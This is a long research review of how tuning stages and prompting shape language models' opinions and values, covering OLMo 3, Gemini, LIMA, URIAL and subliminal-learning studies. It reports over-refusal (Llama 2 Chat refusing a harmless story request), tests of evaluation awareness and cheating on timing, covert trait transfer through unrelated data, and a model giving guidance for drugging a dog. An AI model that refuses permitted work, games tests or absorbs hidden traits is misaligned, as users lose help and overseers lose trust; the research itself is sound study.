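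PPO changed almost nothing in the Qwen3 model, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. It probably also matters that PPO scores responses the model itself writes, whereas DPO trains on the responses in the dataset. If a model rarely writes responses opposing immigration, PPO has almost none to reward.

Other results in the appendix contradict the claim that PPO preserves the values from SFT. In one set, oppose-aligned PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54 and to climate action by 0.42, compared with 0.31 and 0.11 for DPO. The appendix gives the same magnitudes for two different models, probably because one set was copied by mistake, but at least one model seems to have changed a lot under PPO.

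Differences in learning rate also complicate the comparison between algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, so DPO ran at a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. A higher learning rate means larger updates to the model, so the modest changes under SimPO may reflect its settings rather than its objective. The experiment therefore can't show which algorithm changes opinions most, though it shows convincingly that preference pairs with opposed stances can change them.

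### OLMo 3, where preference training reversed SFT

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) studies OLMo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI had already tuned and released with its training data and a checkpoint for every stage. The study covers the base model, a first round of SFT on examples with written-out reasoning, a second round of SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO, and final reinforcement learning.

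The values in this study are considerations that influence an answer, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, not positions on political issues. The test, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, has 43,960 queries that each implicitly force a choice between two of 265 values. For example, a request for a joke about a painful subject might set humour against sensitivity. For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 reference responses, seven for each value, ranging from strong opposition to the value (0) to strong support (6). A judge model scored OLMo's response on both scales by comparing it with these references, and the value with the higher score won.

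Sun, Conmy and Engels turned the wins into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value i a score s_i such that

P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Developers usually make the same assumption about human preferences when they train a reward model. A value that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them. Each value appeared in about 330 comparisons on average, so the ranking doesn't require every pair to have been compared. The scores are relative, so a value can rise only if others fall.

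The base model ranked values related to safety low and often complied with harmful requests. Both rounds of SFT raised these values. The second round, whose data included examples designed to teach safe behaviour, raised them more. DPO then lowered them. "Trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness" fell relative to values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom and pleasure". In one case, the model learned during DPO to validate the beliefs of a user with psychosis. Sun, Conmy and Engels note that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had also found that the DPO data made models comply more with harmful requests.

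Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The researchers suggest this is because its rewards came only from tasks with answers that can be checked automatically. Rewarding a correct solution to an equation, for example, doesn't favour one value over another unless the two values happen to be associated with different solutions.

These results don't fit a rule that SFT sets a model's values and preference optimisation doesn't change them. They are consistent with the value-gap explanation, because OLMo's DPO data apparently contrasted complying with requests and refusing them, even if nobody intended to teach the model to be less safe.

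### Refusal as a confounder

Many of the 265 values could have risen or fallen together because of a single habit, refusing requests. For some values, the reference response that shows the strongest support is nearly always a refusal. For example, the response rated as most supportive of intellectual property rights may be a refusal to copy something. A model that becomes more cautious about everything will then score higher on intellectual property, even if it hasn't learned anything about copyright.

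Sun, Conmy and Engels gave each value a refusal score, the fraction of the value's highest-scoring reference responses that are refusals. They compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. The Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them low, with strong correlations in both cases. A model's value ranking may therefore largely reflect how readily it refuses.

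The researchers wrote a revised test with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse and reference responses that contained no refusals, so a model couldn't gain points simply by refusing. The revised test's rankings still correlated with the refusal scores from the original test, but less strongly. Values that had been associated with refusal continued to move together even when refusing was no longer the way to express them.

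The researchers favour the interpretation that a broader tendency towards safety underlies both the refusals and the values. Their analysis of the models' internal activity supports this. They represented each of 265 values as a direction in that activity and found that two dimensions accounted for much of the variation among the directions. One separated safe from unsafe values, and the other separated emotion from logic. However, the revised test uses less dangerous queries, so it may miss changes that appear only when a user asks for something harmful.

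The WildChat results have the same problem, because GPT-4o was instructed to count avoiding a stance as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues link WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse too often. The 0.73 rise in neutral responses on abortion is a real change in what the model writes, but it may reflect a change in the model's willingness to answer more than a change in which side it would take.

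The smaller changes among responses that take a side are better evidence about opinions. With Alpaca, for example, support replaced opposition on immigration while the neutral share stayed the same. The synthetic pairs also provide this kind of evidence, because their two responses take opposing positions and neither is meant to be a refusal.

### Gemini after SFT alone

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, provides rare evidence from leading closed models. The team applied SFT with Gemini's own data mix to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

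The team compared the SFT-only models with the production models on how often they made the wrong choice in dilemmas about alignment, noticed that they were in a test, answered harmful requests, and refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The team also asked the models to speed up a program and checked whether they cheated on the timing. In another test, automatic raters assessed responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two groups of models behaved very similarly on most of these measures.

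The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. It attributes the behaviour to pretraining and SFT combined, but one reader pointed out that nobody can tell how much SFT added without results from the pretrained models on the same tests. Another reader suggested that Google's later-stage safety training might simply be ineffective, in which case the result would reflect one company's methods rather than the limits of reinforcement learning.

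Who wrote the SFT examples also matters. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a follow-up, calls them "rollouts", the usual term for model-generated responses. If an earlier Gemini trained with reinforcement learning wrote them, SFT could pass on values that reinforcement learning had produced in that model. The follow-up also reports that removing examples with an undesirable property often fails to remove the property from the model. SFT may therefore be the stage that determines a behaviour even when no identifiable group of examples is responsible for it.

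Google's finding is evidence that later training can leave a wide range of behaviour almost unchanged in a large commercial model, as PPO did with stances in some of the small open models. It doesn't show when Gemini acquires a political lean, because none of the tests covered opinions on public issues.

### Contrast in the data

The differences between these studies make more sense in light of what each stage trains the model to change. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, so its effect depends on how much those differ from what the model would already write. The difference is large when a base model that argues about abortion is trained on responses that decline to. It shrinks as the model learns, which fits the finding that drift happens early.

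The effect of preference optimisation depends mostly on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, but also on how they compare with the model's own responses. Sun, Conmy and Engels trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The model became less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. Even the chosen responses were much less safe than the model's own, and training on them apparently moved it towards their lower standard.

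Sun, Conmy and Engels ran DPO on a subset of OLMo's own DPO data, once as published and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The swapped version, which favoured the safer values that the model already had, changed the ranking more, although the contrast was the same size in both. This agrees with the DPO results for Qwen3, where one direction was usually easier than the other.

The researchers also split datasets by the direction in which each example was expected to push the model. Fine-tuning on only the safer half of WildChat made OLMo 3 safer than fine-tuning on all of it. Likewise, the less safe half of the HH-RLHF data on helpfulness made the model less safe than the full set did. Examples that pull in opposite directions evidently partly cancel, so a large dataset full of opinions can have a small net effect. For the same reason, the direction in which a preference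 dataset pushes a model depends on how the chosen responses lean compared with the rejected ones, which a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, such as the one by Ceron and colleagues, doesn't measure.

The average contrast only partly explains the changes in values. Sun, Conmy and Engels used it to predict which values would rise or fall, and their predictions were usually better than chance but far from exact. They couldn't predict the size of the changes, which also depends on learning rate and length of training, as the unequal settings in the Llama and Qwen experiments illustrate.

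In all of these studies, SFT came before preference optimisation, so it started from the model whose responses were least like an assistant's and had the most to change. The results therefore can't separate the effect of SFT as a method from the effect of going first.

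## How tuning magnifies the opinions in its data

The contrast within a tuning dataset helps explain which way a model's opinions move, but not how far. If 60% of the opinions in the data favour one side, the tuned model might take that side 60% of the time or nearly always. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the mix of opinions and the training method. On the questions used in training, the models usually became more one-sided than the data.

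### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

The team used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions, and kept those for which two groups of Americans' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. It compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who have a high school education or less (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). It trained on half of each set and held back the rest. Each training question appeared in 25 wordings, and each wording was labelled with one group's most common answer. The share of labels from the first group in each pair ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

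Training started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. These base models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions, so they had no usable opinion score. Training therefore always began with SFT, which taught them to answer with an option number. Some models received only SFT, and others then received DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture.

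GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer is scored against the others. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the score, called the advantage, as

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers at a time. For a 70% Democratic mixture, each time a prompt came up, they rewarded the Democratic answer with probability 0.7 and the Republican answer otherwise.

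### Agreement and amplification

The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first group's most common answer, divided by the number on which it matches either group's. Suppose a model trained on 70% Democratic labels gives the Democratic answer to 81 questions, the Republican answer to 9, and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 0.90.

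The amplification score is the model's agreement with the first group minus that group's share of the labels, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. When the first group supplies less than half of the labels, the score is the share minus the agreement, so a model with an agreement of 0.10 after training on a 30% mixture also scores 0.20.

The table shows the published amplification scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. They cover the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding the balanced one. A model that always sided with the larger group would score +25, and one that stayed evenly split would score −25.

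| Training path | Questions covered in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, tuning amplified the opinions in its data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. Paths ending in GRPO amplified them least. On questions held out of training, agreement followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and then levelled off. The models had therefore generalized to some extent, though much less for education than for party or religion.

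The models probably did not carry over an opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers ascending, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too. A model trained on mainly Democratic answers now tended to give Republican ones, because it had learned to prefer certain option numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to option order, but that doesn't show that these models learned positions on the issues. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT alone and much more after later stages.

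### From a majority to near-unanimity

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that perfectly learned a mixture with 60% Democratic answers might give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. Its most probable answer would then always be the Democratic one, so its agreement score would be 1, even though its probabilities matched the data exactly.

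If the labels in the 60% party mixture fall randomly across each question's 25 wordings, about 15% of questions will have more Republican labels than Democratic ones, and a model that learned the labels perfectly would score only about 0.85. Llama scored 0.72 after SFT on this mixture, so the scoring rule alone could account for all of the amplification.

Liu and colleagues checked for this by computing agreement from full answer distributions. They measured how far the model's distribution was from each group's real survey answers, using the Wasserstein distance. They then set

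agreement = 1/2 + (distance to group 2 − distance to group 1) / (2 × distance between the groups)

Amplification fell for all five paths, most of all for SFT, but remained positive. The team concludes that taking the top answer doesn't cause the amplification.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the two groups often have similar distributions. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question with two options. A model that has learned a mixture with 60% Democratic labels says "yes" with probability 0.6, so it is 0.05 from the Democrats and 0.15 from the Republicans, who are 0.10 apart. Its agreement score is 1/2 + 0.10/0.20 = 1, which again indicates maximum amplification even though the model reproduces its training data exactly. Comparing the model's probability for the Democratic answer directly with the share of Democratic labels would avoid the problem.

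The models' confidence, measured from 0 (all options are equally probable) to 1 (one option has all the probability), is more informative. With a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. So SFT left the models unsure, as it should when the data are evenly split, while DPO changed the distribution itself, making them fairly certain of one answer to each question.

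The preference-optimisation formula explains why DPO can do this. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population in which a share s of raters prefers one of two answers. At the optimum,

tuned odds = starting odds × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to the tenth power. A 60% majority has odds of 1.5, so tuning multiplies the model's starting odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the model initially gave the majority's opinion a 50% probability, it ends up giving it 98%. Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80% majority raises this to 99.9999%. Evenly split data leaves the starting odds unchanged, so DPO's high confidence on balanced data must have another source. One possibility is chance imbalances in the labels for individual questions,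 which the tenth power would magnify.

By the same reasoning, GRPO should have amplified the most, because the team ran it without a KL penalty. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), training without that penalty should give even a 51% majority all the probability. Yet the paths ending in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO runs out of training signal. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight samples for a prompt will match about 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. DPO had already made the models confident, which would explain why GRPO had the weakest effect after DPO. A low amplification score may then mean that training stalled before reaching a more one-sided result, rather than that GRPO accurately reproduces the mix of opinions in its data.

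Reasoning before answering also reduced amplification. The team trained separate models on examples in which GPT-5.4 had written a short argument for the assigned answer. These models' agreement scores stayed close to the mixture on covered questions, and on held-out questions the scores varied less with the mixture than those of models that answered directly. After reasoning, the models were still almost certain of each answer, so the balance came from giving Democratic answers to some questions and Republican answers to others. A user who asked one question repeatedly would probably still hear only one side.

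### Undoing a learned preference

To see whether further training could remove a preference, the team used SFT on the party questions to make eleven Llama models whose agreement ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. The team then trained each model again on every mixture.

A second round of SFT restored equal agreement in all eleven models when 40% to 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. This is consistent with SFT having no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

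DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, as the formula predicts. The model trained only on Republican answers needed about 70% Democratic examples to reach balance, and the one trained only on Democratic answers needed between 60% and 70% Republican examples. The formula gives similar figures. With a β of 0.1, it takes 61% opposing examples to cancel starting odds of 99 to 1, and 72% to cancel odds of 10,000 to 1.

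GRPO failed completely on the all-Republican model, which stayed Republican even when only Democratic answers earned a reward, presumably because it almost never produced one. Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences even harder to remove. After DPO followed by GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models. A developer who finds a lean in a finished assistant may therefore do better with balanced SFT than with balanced preference pairs, although SFT will also amplify any imbalance left in the new data.

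Later training can reverse a model's preference without erasing it. Liu and colleagues took models that SFT had made Republican and later training had made Democratic, and halved the change that the last stage had made to the weights. On covered questions, 94% of the Democratic answers flipped back to Republican ones if the last stage was DPO, compared with 38% if it was a second round of SFT. When both stages had favoured the same party, almost none flipped. Two models with the same survey score can therefore differ in how easily their opinions revert.

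### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often use one model's answers to train a smaller one, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions pass from the first model, the teacher, to the smaller one, the student, when the training questions have nothing to do with opinions. They chose pairs of tuned Llama models that favoured opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions on pronoun resolution, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained three small base models on the answers and compared the students of the two teachers in each pair.

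On average, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every path, group pair, student model and dataset, but the differences were small. The teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 percentage points apart on covered questions, while the students' were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, depending on the student model. The students' gap amounts to a few answers on 100 party questions.

A habit of choosing a particular option number may also explain some of this transfer. In the pronoun test, which has two numbered options, one pair of teachers differed by 65 points in how often they chose "1". A student could copy that habit and apply it to survey questions. The general knowledge test used letters and the mathematics problems had free-form answers, so transfer from those two datasets is better evidence that students picked up something other than a number habit.

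This transfer resembles subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. They found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. In the opinion study, two of the three students came from different model families than their teachers, and one of these, OLMo 2 1B, showed the largest gap. Either subliminal learning doesn't always require a shared base model, or the answers contained some more ordinary trace of the teachers' training.

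Political preferences can transfer strongly in some conditions. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on number sequences from a copy prompted to favour Donald Trump. The trained model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Liu and colleagues used LoRA for their student models. They found even stronger amplification when they repeated the amplification experiment with full training, but that test did not include distillation.

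### How much opinion ordinary tuning data contain

The experiment used far more explicit opinion than developers normally put in tuning data. To approximate a normal dataset, Liu and colleagues added up to five general knowledge questions for every opinion question, and amplification decreased only slightly. Even at five to one, a sixth of the examples were survey answers. By contrast, about 2.5% of the OLMo 3 tuning documents that Ceron and colleagues classified leaned left or right, and most of those are probably not direct answers to survey questions.

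Even a small amount of opinionated data can have an effect if it is one-sided. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports that 100 ideological examples were enough to shift a model's leaning, including on topics they didn't cover. But those examples were written to push in one direction, whereas ordinary tuning data mixes opposing opinions with many neutral responses.

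Reducing each group to its most common answer also removes the disagreement within it, so even a model that perfectly reproduced an entirely "Democratic" dataset would give more uniform answers than Democrats do. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models might amplify a mixture of opinions more or less than these did.

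## Assistants made with little or no tuning: LIMA and URIAL

Developers usually tune assistants on far more data than the survey answers used in the previous section's experiments. Two research teams made usable assistants with much less, one with 1,000 training examples and the other with a prompt and no training. Their experiments support the claim that the base model already had the assistant's knowledge and skills, but not that it already had the assistant's values.

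That claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that nearly everything a model knows or can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning teaches a base model to choose a helpful reply from the many continuations it could write, so a rather small set of examples should be enough. The hypothesis doesn't mention opinions, and it isn't clear how they would fit. Support for open borders, for example, isn't knowledge, and it is a format only in a very loose sense.

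### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform tone that they thought suitable for a helpful assistant. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples using SFT, with no preference optimisation, and called the result LIMA.

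To test it, they gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other assistants, as they were in April 2023, and asked crowd workers which response was better, with ties allowed. LIMA's response was preferred or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It also tended to do better than a LLaMA model of the same size that the team had trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. LIMA lost to GPT-4 and Claude more often than not, but it came surprisingly close for a model with so little tuning.

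The team also tested a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style raised the grade by about half a point compared with unfiltered ones. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, although the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. In a separate test with the large model, adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

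So the choice of examples mattered more than their number, and the team chose them carefully. It kept highly rated Stack Exchange answers but dropped any written in the first person, which probably removed many personal opinions. It also wrote 13 examples in which the assistant wholly or partly refuses a harmful or offensive request and explains why.

LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, LIMA replied, "It is unethical to try to break up a happy couple." When another user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA wrote as though it had quietened dogs with Benadryl before, and included guidelines for giving the drug. We can't tell whether the moral judgement in the first reply came from LLaMA or from the training examples, because Zhou and colleagues didn't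 compare LIMA with the untuned model.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the base model's weights unchanged. After comparing base and tuned models token by token, they developed a prompting method called URIAL, which works as follows:

1. The prompt opens by explaining that it contains conversations between a person and an AI assistant. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, in instructions adapted from those for Llama 2 Chat.
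2. Three example questions follow, each with a full answer. One user wants to torture a friend who stole money, another is a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a third asks about types of renewable energy.
3. The user's own question comes last, in the same layout, and the base model continues the text with an answer.

The instructions and examples take up 1,011 tokens and stay the same for every question. Lin and colleagues rewrote the example answers in a style they had noticed in ChatGPT and GPT-4. A typical answer opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list where one is useful, and ends with a friendly summary or a reminder about safety.

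They evaluated the method on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 were harmful requests, and ChatGPT scored the answers to these for safety. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average of all six scores and the second is the safety score alone. The plain prompt contains only the question and a simple template.

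| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |

With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored higher than Mistral-Instruct and Llama 2 Chat. The smaller Llama 2 model scored lower than its chat version, almost entirely because of a lower safety score. On the other five dimensions, the two averaged 4.34 and 4.36. Human ratings showed less difference than GPT-4's. The human judges rated over 70% of the pairs they compared as ties, and in the rest they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

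Models with similar scores can behave differently. When asked for a twist for a murder mystery, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused and warned that such stories might upset people. The base model with URIAL suggested ten twists. In this case URIAL didn't reproduce the tuned model's caution, which most users would probably prefer.

### The values in the prompt

Of the six dimensions, safety is the most value-laden, and URIAL raised its score the most. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the safety score rose by 2.72 points over the plain prompt, while the other five rose by 1.18 on average. But URIAL's prompt includes the values that earn a high safety score. It forbids harmful, unethical, racist and sexist content and allows the assistant to "reject to answer some controversial topics". In its first example, the assistant refuses to help with torture and adds that violence is not a solution.

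The same base model behaved differently with other prompts. Lin and colleagues also prompted it with question-and-answer pairs from large instruction datasets, choosing those most similar to each new question. With these prompts, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 3.98 for helpfulness, not far below its 4.22 with URIAL, but only 2.17 for safety, meaning that it would also help with harmful requests. Adding five examples to URIAL, including one about safety, raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97.

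So the base model could act as a cautious or a reckless assistant, depending largely on the prompt. In the terms used earlier, both dispositions were latent on prompting, but caution was not latent by default, since the model's safety score was 1.57 with the plain prompt.

The same problem would affect a survey of opinions. URIAL's example answer about renewable energy calls renewable sources "our best hope" for sustainable energy use. If a researcher used this prompt to ask a base model about climate policy, the prompt would already contain a favourable opinion on a closely related subject. Its permission to avoid controversial topics could also produce neutral answers that look like the model's own tendency to stay neutral. Lin and colleagues found that a different set of three examples gave almost the same average score, 4.64, but that shows only that the quality of the answers was stable.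 Testing whether the opinions were stable too would require repeating the survey with different positions in the examples.

### How closely a prompted base model matches its tuned version

The evaluations of LIMA and URIAL measured the quality of responses, not the opinions in them, and a response can be clear, detailed and engaging whichever side it takes. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* did examine stances, using 434 disputed questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. As described earlier, Llama 2 7B usually took one side, while its chat version usually presented both.

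The researchers also tested the base model with URIAL, and its stance became more consistent from one sample to the next, as it does after tuning. Its wording still varied more than the chat model's. Two responses from the plain base model shared 17% of their distinct word stems on average, compared with 23% with URIAL and 36% for the chat model. URIAL therefore closed about a third of the gap in wording between the base and chat models, compared with about 70% of the gap in helpfulness.

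In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make base models reproduce the answers of their tuned versions by adding more and more information to the prompt. They started with the tuned model's answers to other questions, then chose questions similar to the new one. The most effective prompts included a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to the new question itself.

Similarity here is the number of word stems that two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the summaries, the base version of Llama 2 scored 0.33 against the chat model on a set of open-ended questions, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's own responses. On the disputed questions, the corresponding scores were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison seems to favour the base model, because its score uses the closest of five samples, while the chat model's is an average over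 pairs of responses.

The researchers conclude that tuning doesn't extend what base models can already do as assistants. Their evidence is reasonable for knowledge and writing ability but much weaker for opinions, because a summary of an answer usually includes its position. If the prompt says that the answer will present both sides and the base model then does so, this shows that the model can follow a summary, but not that it would have presented both sides without being told to.

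The researchers also used the open-ended questions to check whether tuning removes useful content. When a base model's response contained information missing from the chat model's, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's response as unhelpful. They found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but caution that this may not hold elsewhere. If GPT-4 also gave blunt, one-sided opinions low helpfulness ratings, losing them would count as an improvement in this test.

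### Why good style can hide poor answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that human preference is a poor test of the hypothesis. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging by LIMA's own instructions, chose the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in only 0.24%. The judge was evidently rewarding the chatbot style, though on questions that required several steps of reasoning about facts, it chose the copy trained for the task.

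Raghavendra and colleagues also trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, because it fits style much better than reasoning.

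Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, may be another exception. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* that one such model kept diverging from ordinary models as its answers grew longer.

These tests don't cover opinions either, but they raise the question of whether opinions change quickly, like style, or slowly, like skill in mathematics. Earlier sections suggest that they can change quickly. In one study, 100 ideological examples shifted models' political leaning, and Bhatia and colleagues found that most stance changes during SFT had happened by the first saved checkpoint. This makes sense if the base model can already argue for either side, since training then only has to change how often it argues for each.

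### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to resolve this with a definition. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ

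The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of added weights. Its length, measured in bits, excludes the model's own weights. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built programs of many sizes and recorded how well each performed. Every result is an upper limit because a shorter program might exist.

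Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, while none of the base models had exceeded 29.6% without help. This definition also addresses the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, because it allows a higher score to require a longer program. A model may need thousands of examples to gain the last few points of accuracy even if a few hundred bytes achieve most of it. But under this definition the hypothesis no longer has a clear threshold, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program, or how high a score, would count as superficial.

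They also compared checkpoints from before and after tuning. The base version of OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, while the tuned version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Tuning had made a hard-to-reach ability easy to reach. Some of this effect may have come from the tuning data, which included training data for the same test.

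The tasks in this study were mainly mathematics, translation and instruction following, but the definition helps explain why small amounts of tuning can change a model's opinions so much. Suppose a base model can write in the voice of 1,000 different people, each with a full set of political views. Specifying one of them takes about 10 bits, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. Specifying a separate answer to each of the 46 support-or-oppose questions in the election survey by Aldahoul and colleagues takes 46 bits. A real prompt would be longer because it has to be in words, but still short.

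By this measure, almost any value profile is superficial, whether liberal, conservative or evasive, because a few examples can make it appear. But the choice of examples still determines which profile appears. Liu and colleagues got Democratic or Republican survey answers from the same base models by changing the labels, and Bhatia and colleagues got different stances on immigration from WildChat and Alpaca. A developer therefore can't disclaim responsibility for an assistant's opinions on the grounds that tuning added very little information.

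### Tuning as the choice of a character

A few examples may have a large effect because they indicate what kind of character is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an article on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The characters are based on "entities appearing in training data", including real people and fictional characters.

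On this view, tuning data with no political content could still change a model's opinions, because traits occur together in the pretraining text. If people who write patient, well-organised explanations also tend to hold certain political views, tuning on such explanations could select a character who holds those views. That would fit Rozado's suggestion that fine-tuning without political content might reveal a political lean from the pretraining corpus. It would also explain LIMA's reply about the neighbour's dog, where the model seems to have switched from the assistant character to a forum user with experience of sedating pets.

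*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default Assistant character corresponds to a direction in models' internal activity. Deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can push a model away from the Assistant end of this direction. The direction also seems to encode the character types the Assistant draws on, which is some evidence that tuning didn't build the Assistant's traits from nothing. But this doesn't show that the Assistant's political opinions came from those characters.

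An obvious objection is that the first chatbots had no earlier chatbot character to select. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* notes that the first proper chatbot had no training data about its own persona. It suggests that developers specified a manner (cheerful, helpful, unwilling to embarrass the company) and the base model inferred what sort of person behaves that way. The Assistant could then be a blend of existing characters, such as a customer service agent and a reference librarian. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since some blend from a large enough stock of characters could match nearly any value profile.

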